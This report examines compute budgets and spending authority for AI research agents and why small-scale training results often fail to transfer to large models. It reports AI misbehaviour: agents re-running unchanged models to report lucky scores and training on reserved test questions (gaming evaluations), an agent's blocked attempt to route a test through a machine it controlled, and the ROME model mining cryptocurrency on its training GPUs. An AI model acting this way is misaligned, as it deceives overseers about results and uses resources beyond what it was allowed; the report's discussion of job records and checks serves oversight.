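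On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is how accurately the model predicts text, which would tie the threshold to capability rather than the price of a run.

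Mowshowitz thinks the safety-case proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. His point also applies to smaller teams, because a research lead whose project is behind schedule has a reason to approve a job that might rescue it.

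### Wide or narrow authority

Jenkins argues for wide authority. He told Lichtenberg that the benefits of AI currently outweigh the waste, including an occasional surprise bill of $1,000. The ten-week project supports his view for small research jobs, because reviewing each one would have cost more than most of the jobs did. Requiring approval could also make an agent too cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin found that after a bold idea failed, their agent retreated to small changes until someone prompted it to be bold again. A reviewer who often refused unusual experiments might strengthen that tendency.

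Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the $14,000 key theft, argues for narrow authority, and InfoQ quotes his rule as "Guardrails first, autonomy second." He would block expensive machines before giving an agent any cloud credentials, so that the agent can launch only small machines and do less damage. Lehane (2026) of OpenAI says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. OpenAI also required an evaluation of its Astra model's behaviour before wider internal use.

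Jenkins and Schmidt have different losses in mind. Jenkins could absorb a $1,000 loss and had decided to take the risk himself. Schmidt's example is an agency whose normal bill was at most $15 a month. It is better to give an agent that runs contained experiments on a capped account wide authority over small jobs, because reviewing each job costs more than it saves. An agent with a general cloud key needs much narrower authority until the team restricts what the key can buy.

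The team can also give the agent more authority as its record improves. If checks of finished jobs show that p has fallen from 20% to 5%, the threshold in the example rises from $330 to $1,320. The team should return to a cautious estimate of p when it changes the model or moves to a new type of job, because the old record may no longer apply.

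## How agents use a budget they can see

An agent that stays within its limits can still spend its money badly. In several experiments published in 2026, agents could check their remaining budget at any time. Many stopped with more than half of it unspent, and one ran out of money with about four days left.

### Doubling an agent's budget

In *RSIGym*, an agent tries to improve a small language model by changing its training data, its training settings and its harness, which is the program that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. The agent sees the cost of each request and can check its balance at any time. Meng and colleagues gave two agents $1,000 per run instead of the usual $500 on two tests, to see whether the larger budget would help. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to fix in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks to complete by typing commands.

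| Agent and test | Score with $500 | Score with $1,000 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, SWE-bench Verified | 50.3% | At least 53.3% | At least +3 |
| Astra, SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% | 38.0% | +2.3 |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.1% | 24.0% | +1.9 |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.0% | 21.0% | −6.0 |

Three of the four pairs improved. Only Astra's two gains were smaller than 3 points, so Opus 5 gained at least 3 points on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and did worse.

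These results don't show whether the extra money helped or did harm, because each score comes from a single run. If the attempts at test tasks succeed or fail independently, luck in the final tests alone could typically shift each comparison by up to about 4 points, which is more than either of Astra's gains. An agent rerun with the same budget would also choose different experiments and might produce a better or worse model.

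In the main experiment, each of the six agents had a total budget of $2,500 for the five tests. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score each agent closed, on average.

| Agent | Spent out of $2,500 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $1,910 | 48% |
| Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 41% |
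| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 21% |

The two agents that spent least also ranked last. Among the other four, those that spent more didn't tend to do better. GPT-6 Sol stopped so early that on two of the tests it submitted a model without completing a single trial evaluation, though it had more than enough budget left for one.

More training, the obvious use for spare money, often made the model worse. The more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of ten comparisons from these runs, although each comparison used only a small set of tasks.

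In a separate run without internet access, Opus 5 spent $469 producing training examples and training nine versions of the model. It increased the number of examples from 45 to 1,691, but the score didn't improve. The agent eventually found that its data mixed the model's reasoning into the final answers, which taught the model to stop reasoning. It fixed the format, but the version it submitted still scored 7.9%, compared with 10.5% for the untrained model. A close look at one of the first trained versions might have revealed the formatting problem for a few dollars.

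### Agents and human experts with equal GPU time

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same budget of 40 hours on one H100. Both left the programming to the same coding agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the comparison.

The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to match. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

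compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ GPU time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reached that score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead.

The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it would need about 17 hours to match an expert's 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. Fable 5.1's multiplier was about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. The standard was demanding because it compared the best human attempt with an average of the model's runs. However, the experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now do.

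An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in pay. An agent can therefore cost less than an expert even if it wastes some GPU time.

The transcripts show where some of that waste comes from. The strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), so it couldn't tell a real improvement from luck. It also combined several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled runs only when the code had a fault. Humans tended to change one thing at a time, which made it easier to abandon an idea partway through.

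Newer models make better use of the last part of a budget. 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. More than half of Fable 5.1's runs would still have gained nothing from extending the budget from 30 to 40 hours.

An agent can also use more tokens on thinking to reduce the GPU time its experiments need. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. The model then often predicted a numerical result before each experiment and listed the results that would make it stop early. It needed about 28% less GPU time to reach the same score, though the confidence interval includes zero saving, and each run cost 53% more in total.

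Whether the extra thinking is worth its cost depends on how many GPUs each experiment uses. The reported cost ratios imply that it cost very roughly $140 per run. With one GPU, it would save about 11 hours, worth $33 at the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. With eight GPUs, the same 11 hours would be worth $264, which is more than the extra thinking cost.

*TasteVal* is a favourable setting for agents because every task has a quick, reliable score to improve. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts also never attempted the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. Still, a drop this large suggests that agents use their budgets much better when someone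 else has defined what counts as an improvement.

### A GPU budget planned but not used

In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents had 12 hours of GPU time to train a model that writes database queries. The researchers published the records of one agent that planned its use of this time in detail and then used little more than a third of it. A planning agent assigned one hour to testing the original model, up to 8.3 hours to training, and half an hour to saving checkpoints and shutting down. It left the remaining 2.2 hours unassigned.

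A second agent carried out the plan and used only 4.5 of the 12 GPU-hours. The initial tests took about half an hour, training took 2.3 hours, and producing answers with the trained model took 1.7.

Even those 4.5 GPU-hours may overstate what the work needed. The agent was supposed to use one GPU, but every job held three. The planner hadn't asked for the extra two, but the software counted them against the budget. The jobs lasted about 1.5 hours in total, so if they could use only one of the GPUs, two-thirds of the GPU-hours were wasted. A limit of one GPU per job would prevent this mistake, but a limit on total GPU-hours doesn't while there is budget left.

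Another agent, which planned and carried out its own work, reserved at least 50 minutes of GPU time for the final tests. This was too little because the reserve was based on one GPU, while the tests again used three and took 2.4 GPU-hours. The agent had enough time left because training had stopped early, when further updates no longer improved the results. If training had used everything outside the reserves, the final tests would have run out of time.

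The first agent stopped with 7.5 GPU-hours left, enough to repeat its main training run three times. Stopping early can be sensible when a model is no longer improving, but the agent could have used the time to compare the two starting models that the rules allowed, or to try another training method. Liu and colleagues found that agents generally neglected such comparisons. The human engineer who did the original work trained more than 100 versions over four months. At the illustrative price, the agent's unused time was worth about $22, a small saving if another version would have met the customer's requirements.

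### Two rejected papers

Unlike database queries, which can be tested, open-ended research often has no agreed score, so the agent has to judge whether an experiment is worth the budget it would use. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal values. The other required a warning system that detects when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate.

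Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for calls to language models, separate credit for GPUs, and six days, including a one-day extension. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers helped set the budgets and later reviewed the agents' work.

One agent spent about $1,130 of its $3,000 and the other about $1,235. Both had instructions encouraging them to use what remained, and they checked their balances often. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

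The reviewers' main objections included small, hand-picked or artificial data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The agents had enough money for broader tests, but they gave up on their more ambitious ideas after a few weak tests. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for couldn't work.

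Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They told the agents not to start writing in the first 48 hours unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough. They also supplied a reviewing sub-agent, which never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded to its criticism mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the reviews called for a different approach.

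When the team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an outer program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. Instead of underspending, the agent used all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas and began larger tests of a promising one only when little was left. It then had a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The paper had many of the same faults as the earlier ones, which suggests that making an agent keep working can prevent underspending without improving the results.

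The study covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others can check the judgement. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU work. Humans helped only with repairs to the software that ran the agents and other practical matters.

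A larger budget therefore helps only an agent that can identify useful experiments to run. Doubling the $3,000 would not have helped the two agents that left more than half of it unspent, and the third might have tried twice as many ideas before running out again. Before raising a limit, a team can ask the agent to name the strongest objection to its current result and the experiment that would address it. If the agent has no good answer, the team has little reason to expect a larger budget to help.

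### Paying for a luckier score

An agent can also waste compute by measuring the same thing repeatedly and keeping the best result. In 26 of 39 flagged attempts in a study Anthropic published in August 2026, the agent re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Each re-run was within the agent's compute budget, so a budget check would not have blocked it.

Suppose a model's true score is 60% and chance shifts each measurement by about one point (one standard deviation). If the agent runs the test ten times and reports the highest score, it will report about 61.5% on average. The apparent gain of 1.5 points is due entirely to chance, but it is larger than many real improvements.

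Anthropic's April study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, found that limiting the number of scoring submissions suppressed cheating only when the limit was very tight. One possible reason is that even a few tests can produce a lucky score. With five tests instead of ten, the best score would still average about 61.2%, so halving the allowance would remove only a quarter of the false gain. With two tests, it would average about 60.6%. Other kinds of cheating may respond differently to a limit.

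A very tight limit also harms honest agents, which need scores to decide what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid much of this conflict by using two sets of test questions. The agent sees its scores on one set and chooses a final version, which is then scored on the other set, so a lucky score on the first set doesn't raise the final result.

Testing on too few tasks can mislead an agent that isn't trying to cheat. In one *RSIGym* run, the open model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve a copy of itself and compared versions on only six tasks. The best version scored 75%, up from 58%. On all 37 tasks, its official score was 56.3%, slightly below the original model's 56.7%. Comparing the versions on more tasks before making the final choice would have been a better use of the budget than another training run.

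Repeating a test on an unchanged model can be legitimate. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* repeated runs to find out how much chance affected their scores. It is cheating if the researcher keeps and reports only the highest score instead of all the results. A rule against repeated tests would stop the cheating, but also the most useful check on whether a small improvement is real.

### GPUs diverted to cryptocurrency mining

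A more serious misuse occurred during the training of ROME, a language model designed to carry out tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports that the model used some of the GPUs allotted to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns digital money through large amounts of computation, and it was unrelated to the model's assigned tasks.

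The team discovered the problem one morning when its firewall reported attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of mining, all coming from the training servers. They first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in their security settings. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so the team compared their times with records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the model was running code, and the team found from the logs that the model had started the activity itself.

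The team says that no prompt asked for mining and that the tasks didn't require it. The model was being trained with reinforcement learning, and the team regards the mining as a side effect of that training. The account comes only from the team, and the paper doesn't establish why the model did it or give the number of GPU-hours lost.

ROME was the model being trained, not an agent running research, but an agent could also mine cryptocurrency on any GPUs it controls. A quota of eight GPUs wouldn't stop it from mining on those eight. If the team has already reserved the machines, the bill may not change either, and the loss would show up only as slower research.

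### What a quota measures and what job records add

A quota measures only the amount used, not the purpose or scientific value of the work. Four jobs that each used 48 GPU-hours and cost $144 would look the same on a budget meter. To tell them apart, a team needs a record of what each job did.

| What the agent did with 48 GPU-hours | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Ran an experiment that settled a question | The purpose written beforehand, the result, and the decision that followed |
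| Tested one unchanged model repeatedly and reported the best score | An identifier for the exact model, with every score it received |
| Trained on data in the wrong format | A copy of the training data and sample answers from the trained model |
| Mined cryptocurrency | The programs that ran and the outside addresses they contacted |

These records are reliable only if the agent can't edit them. The services in *RSIGym* keep their own copies of the training data and test logs, whatever the agent reports. In the ROME case, the team needed both the firewall's records, which showed when something was wrong, and the model's logs, which showed what had caused it.

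Software can check some records. It can reject a new high score for a model that has already been tested and report the average of all the scores instead. It can also compare the number of GPUs a job holds with the number in the plan, which would have caught the three-GPU mistake in the database study at the first job. Network rules can prevent some misuse. In the *RSIGym* run without internet access, the agent tried to send a test through a machine it controlled, which would have recorded the incoming requests. The network settings blocked the attempt even though the agent had plenty of money left.

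Other checks need judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search each run's records for submissions that broke the rules, then confirmed every flagged case themselves. The most common violation, at 33% of the invalid submissions, was training on the questions reserved for checking progress. The budget meter would have shown such a run as ordinary GPU use.

An experiment can be fully documented and still not have been worth running. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the code reproduced every figure in the papers, but it took experts who had spent months on the same questions to explain why the work fell short. A team would do better to save such expert review for results that are about to be used to justify a much larger run.

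## Why results from small experiments can fail on large models

An agent with a few dozen GPU-hours can test a new training method only on a small model, and someone then has to decide whether the result justifies a much larger run. A small-scale experiment uses a small model, little data or a short training time to predict the result of a larger run. Scale transfer means that the result also holds for larger models or longer training. Results often transfer, but a method that beats the alternatives in every small experiment can still do worse than them at full size, and an agent that runs only small experiments can't find out whether it does.

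### What a small budget limits

For language models, a common approximation gives the arithmetic that one training run needs:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

If an H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second during training, the illustrative job of 48 GPU-hours provides about 7 × 10^19 operations. A widely used rule, known as the Chinchilla ratio after a DeepMind model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the job could train one model of about 760 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. To compare 16 versions in the same 48 GPU-hours, the agent would have to cut each model to 190 million parameters and a quarter of the data. Model size, data, training time and the number of repeats all draw on the same budget, and a limit on any of them can change which method looks best.

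Researchers usually compare methods by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A change in model size alone can reverse the ranking. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model of 35 million parameters reached a lower loss after 36 passes over the same Wikipedia-derived text than after 24. For a model of 80 million parameters, only slightly more than twice the size, 24 passes were clearly better, probably because a larger model memorises repeated text sooner.

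The best optimizer can also depend on the amount of training data. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules for changing a model's parameters at each training step. Muon did best at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The starting program in *Auto-Research Arena* trains on only about 8 tokens per parameter, so an agent there would choose an optimizer for conditions very unlike those of a long run.

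Stopping a run early can also mislead. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, towards the end of a run. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times during that phase. An agent that saves money by cancelling whichever run is behind at the halfway point may cancel the one that would have finished with the lower loss.

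With too few repeats, the agent may choose a method that did better only by luck. Unlike the other three limits, this one can lead the agent to a wrong conclusion even about the small model.

### Two curves that cross

A scaling curve shows how a method's loss falls as its compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Suppose that two methods follow these laws, where C is compute relative to the small run:

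loss of A = 4.0 × C^−0.05

loss of B = 4.4 × C^−0.06

Method B starts with a higher loss, but its loss falls faster. The curves cross where the two losses are equal:

4.0 × C^−0.05 = 4.4 × C^−0.06

C^0.01 = 1.1

C = 1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

| Compute (C) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 | A |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.34 | A |
| 13,800 | 2.48 | 2.48 | Equal |
| 900,000 | 2.02 | 1.93 | B |

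If the small run is the 48 GPU-hour job, the curves cross at about 660,000 GPU-hours, or $2 million at the illustrative price. The last row corresponds to the illustrative frontier run of 43.2 million GPU-hours. At that size, A would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match B, adding roughly $170 million to a $130 million run.

An agent limited to small runs would discard B, which would be the right choice for every model it could train. The mistake would appear only when somebody used A for a very large run.

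A second comparison at C = 100 would give the agent some warning, because A's lead would have shrunk from 0.40 to 0.16. The agent could also use the two comparisons to estimate where the curves cross, but not very precisely. Measuring B's loss at C = 100 just 1% too high would move the estimate from 13,800 to about 190,000, and measuring it 1% too low would move it to about 2,500. The second comparison would also cost $14,400 per method, far more than most of the agents described earlier had to spend.

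### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best historical evidence that some methods help more at large scale, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. For each design, they trained models of different sizes, tuned the learning rates, and measured how much compute it took to reach a given loss.

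The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss that even very small models could achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and estimate a factor of about 77. An agent testing both designs on tiny models would still have picked the Transformer, but it would have badly underestimated the gain.

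The benefit of most improvements to the Transformer since 2017 depended little on model size. Removing several of them together made the model less efficient by a similar factor at every size tested, so a small experiment is a fair guide to changes like these.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI training became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at 2023 levels of compute. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest model the team trained had 29 million parameters. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with Transformers.

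Small experiments contributed to an early mistake about how to balance model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws and concluded that, as compute grows, developers should increase model size much faster than data. As a result, several early large language models had too little training data, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which led to the Chinchilla ratio. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that distort results mostly in small models, such as which parameters to count and how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 levels of compute, the 2020 rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

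Gundlach and colleagues also warn that some algorithms may do worse at small scale and better at large scale, as method B does, but their experiments don't include an example. The Transformer led at every size they tested, so their evidence is stronger for curves having different slopes than for curves crossing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but explains it differently. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up compute and looking for them. If so, the pattern depends on what researchers were looking for, and agents working under small budgets would tend to find methods that suit small models.

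### Speed-ups that shrink as models grow

Optimizers have the opposite problem, in that a gain that looks large in small models shrinks in bigger ones. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon and Soap work on whole matrices of parameters. Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that theirs train a model twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They then calculated the speed-up:

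speed-up = tokens AdamW would need to reach a loss ÷ tokens the other optimizer needed

Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from running AdamW with poor settings. In a recipe that many earlier papers had copied, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speed-ups from Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.15%, so Muon's slightly lower loss didn't visibly improve benchmark scores. Using a fitted scaling law, the team estimated that Muon would end up slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though they didn't train a model of that size.

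Other researchers dispute that the speed-up has to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon and Soap remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The study used different rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step) as the model grew. With the wrong rules, the speed-up quickly disappeared.

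A follow-up by some of the original team supports the same conclusion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10%, while the modified version gained 20 to 30%. At 8 billion parameters, the modified version finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The 8-billion-parameter result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison with hand-chosen settings.

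*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW in image-generating models of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. However, each Muon step took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. An agent could therefore prefer AdamW if its GPU-hours are limited, but Muon if its training data is.

The choice of optimizer also depends on how much tuning the agent's budget allows. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon won every main comparison that gave both the same data. But with a single randomly chosen group of settings for each, Muon was expected to fall 13.66% short of its best result, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. An agent with the budget for only one trial therefore has more to lose from bad settings if it chooses Muon.

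A poorly tuned baseline can make a real gain look much larger than it is. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examined a reported improvement to Muon's weight decay. Carefully tuning the ordinary version removed about 90% of the improvement at small scale. The remaining 10% was real and grew to 21% as the active part of the model became eight times larger. An agent that trusted the original comparison would expect far too much, but dismissing the whole gain as a tuning error would also be wrong.

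Given these disputes, the fall to 1.1 looks more like a result of how researchers tuned Muon than a fixed property of the optimizer. None of the language-model comparisons was run near frontier scale, so they don't show whether Muon's advantage lasts there.

### How often small runs pick the better data

The experiments on designs and optimizers follow a few methods closely but don't give a general rate of wrong choices. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured such a rate for training data in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 collections of text that differed in source and in strictness of filtering. On each collection, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The project used about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $2.5 million at the illustrative price.

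For each pair of collections, the team checked whether the one that scored better on benchmarks with a small model also did so at 1 billion parameters. Runs with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute. Guessing would be right half the time, so the small runs were very useful, but their predictions were still wrong for about one pair in five.

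Wrong choices accumulate when an agent builds each experiment on the last. If it makes five choices, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, it has only a 33% chance of getting all five right.

Ranking collections at one model size can't predict whether their performance curves will cross at a larger size, so Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several sizes. None led to better decisions for the same compute. The curves often appeared to cross, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

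Using the same training settings for every collection may have caused some of the mistakes in this kind of test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model of 125 million parameters on two versions of a collection, one of which had more of its duplicate text removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. A team preparing a large run would tune the learning rate for whichever data it chose, so a comparison at one fixed rate may not show which data would be better after tuning.

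Wang and colleagues suggest using a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual for the small runs. This makes the small models worse, but it mostly removes the side effects of large training steps, which differ between collections. With this change, the ranking of 23 collections at 125 million parameters had a rank correlation above 0.95 with their ranking from tuned models at 1 billion (1 would be a perfect match). The change requires no extra compute, but the evidence for it extends only to 1 billion parameters.

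### When small experiments work well

Lourie and colleagues argue that many small experiments fail because researchers haven't tuned their models enough. They fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried four randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

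Small models were harder to tune than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A new method can therefore look bad in a small model because the agent tried it with unsuitable settings. *Auto-Research Arena* allows 100 launches, which is too few to try 256 settings for even one method.

The search takes little compute if the models are small enough. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. All 256 trials at the smallest size would use less than half a percent of the large run's compute. An agent might learn more from many trials of tiny models, plus a few at larger sizes, than from a handful of runs large enough to use up its compute budget.

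The best settings for a small model also have to be adjusted correctly for a larger one. Maximal update parameterization (µP) is a set of rules that keeps the effect of each training step about the same as a model's width (the number of values each layer passes on) changes. Under µP, a typical layer's AdamW learning rate should be inversely proportional to its width, so if 0.008 works at a width of 512, the rate should be 0.002 at 2,048. Muon's learning rate depends on the ratio between a layer's output and input widths, so it stays the same if both grow by the same factor. An agent that also divided Muon's learning rate by four would make Muon perform worse and might conclude that the optimizer doesn't scale.

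Qiu and colleagues found that µP helps but doesn't work perfectly at realistic widths, and that weight decay needs its own adjustment. Small errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. With an exponent of 0.05, as in method A, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute.

Another approach is to find the best settings at several sizes and fit a formula to them. Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 combinations of model size and data, then predicted the best AdamW settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss from a full search. This is good evidence that researchers can use small experiments to choose settings for a model more than twice as large as any in the fit.

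Predictions become much less reliable as they extend further beyond the model sizes used to fit them. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws that worked for a model about eight times larger than the largest one in the fit. When they extended separate fits much further, the predictions spread widely, because each fit gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The model in the illustrative frontier run is about 950 times the size of the one in the 48 GPU-hour job.

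Lourie and colleagues' test of two Transformer designs shows how much this uncertainty matters. The designs differ in where they place normalization, a step that keeps the network's values in a stable range. When the fit allowed each design its own lowest possible loss, the curves eventually crossed and the older design won. When the fit assumed the same lowest loss for both, the newer design stayed ahead. The researchers chose the newer design because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. An agent could do the same and give little weight to a predicted crossing far beyond its data.

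Small experiments are most trustworthy when they compare model designs or optimizers on the same data, tune each one thoroughly at several sizes, and predict results for a model not much more than ten times larger. Lourie and colleagues exclude changes to the training data from their method, because two models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

### Three causes of failure

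When a promising result disappears in a larger run, the small run may have been too small, the agent may have repeated it too few times, or the behaviour being studied may not exist in small models. Each cause needs a different remedy.

If the experiment used too small a model, its result is correct at that size but doesn't apply to the larger model. Repeating the experiment at the same size would only make the agent more confident in the wrong choice. The agent has to test at least one larger size and check whether the gap between the methods it is comparing grows or shrinks. This is one reason to set aside part of a budget for larger confirmation runs.

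If the agent made too few repeats, the result may be wrong even for the small model. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some text collections, chance alone made benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters vary with a standard deviation of as much as 2 points. If runs vary by that much and one method is truly 1 point better than another, the worse method would score higher 36% of the time with one run of each. With 16 runs of each, its average would be higher about 8% of the time.

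Trying many ideas makes false gains more likely. If an agent tests 20 changes that do nothing, with one run each, the luckiest will appear to improve the score by almost 4 points on average. The gain then vanishes in the larger run, so the change looks as if it works only on small models. A few more runs at the original size would have exposed the false gain for much less money.

An agent can estimate the noise in benchmark scores without extra runs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the variation between saved copies of a model near the end of one run closely tracks the variation between random seeds. In one group of models with 1 billion parameters, scores on a science benchmark varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 copies. The paper also divided the spread of scores between different models by this noise. Small-model rankings held at 1 billion parameters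 more often on benchmarks where this ratio was higher. An agent can therefore use the ratio to choose benchmarks on which its small runs are informative.

If small models don't show the behaviour at all, repeating the experiment or using a slightly larger model won't help. In *DataDecide*, small models did so badly on two mathematics benchmarks that their scores were almost useless for choosing data. Scores on two programming benchmarks looked just as uninformative when *DataDecide* counted correct answers. When it instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, small models picked the better data about 80% of the time. A finer measure can therefore reveal an ability before a model is good enough to pass the test, but it didn't make the mathematics benchmarks useful for choosing data.

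Lourie and colleagues suggest relying on loss to judge changes to the model itself, since models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar abilities. Later training may weaken that link. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. With enough initial training data, AdamW's models outperformed Muon's, and in larger models this happened at a lower ratio of data to parameters. An agent that compared only the loss before fine-tuning could choose the wrong optimizer.

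Behaviour in long agentic tasks is probably the hardest to study with small models. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 1 attempt in 38,000, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 37% of attempts. If a new training method raised a small model's success rate per step from 80% to 90%, both versions would almost certainly score zero on the whole task. The agent could measure single steps instead, but that would miss behaviour that depends on a long history, such as noticing an earlier mistake and recovering from it.

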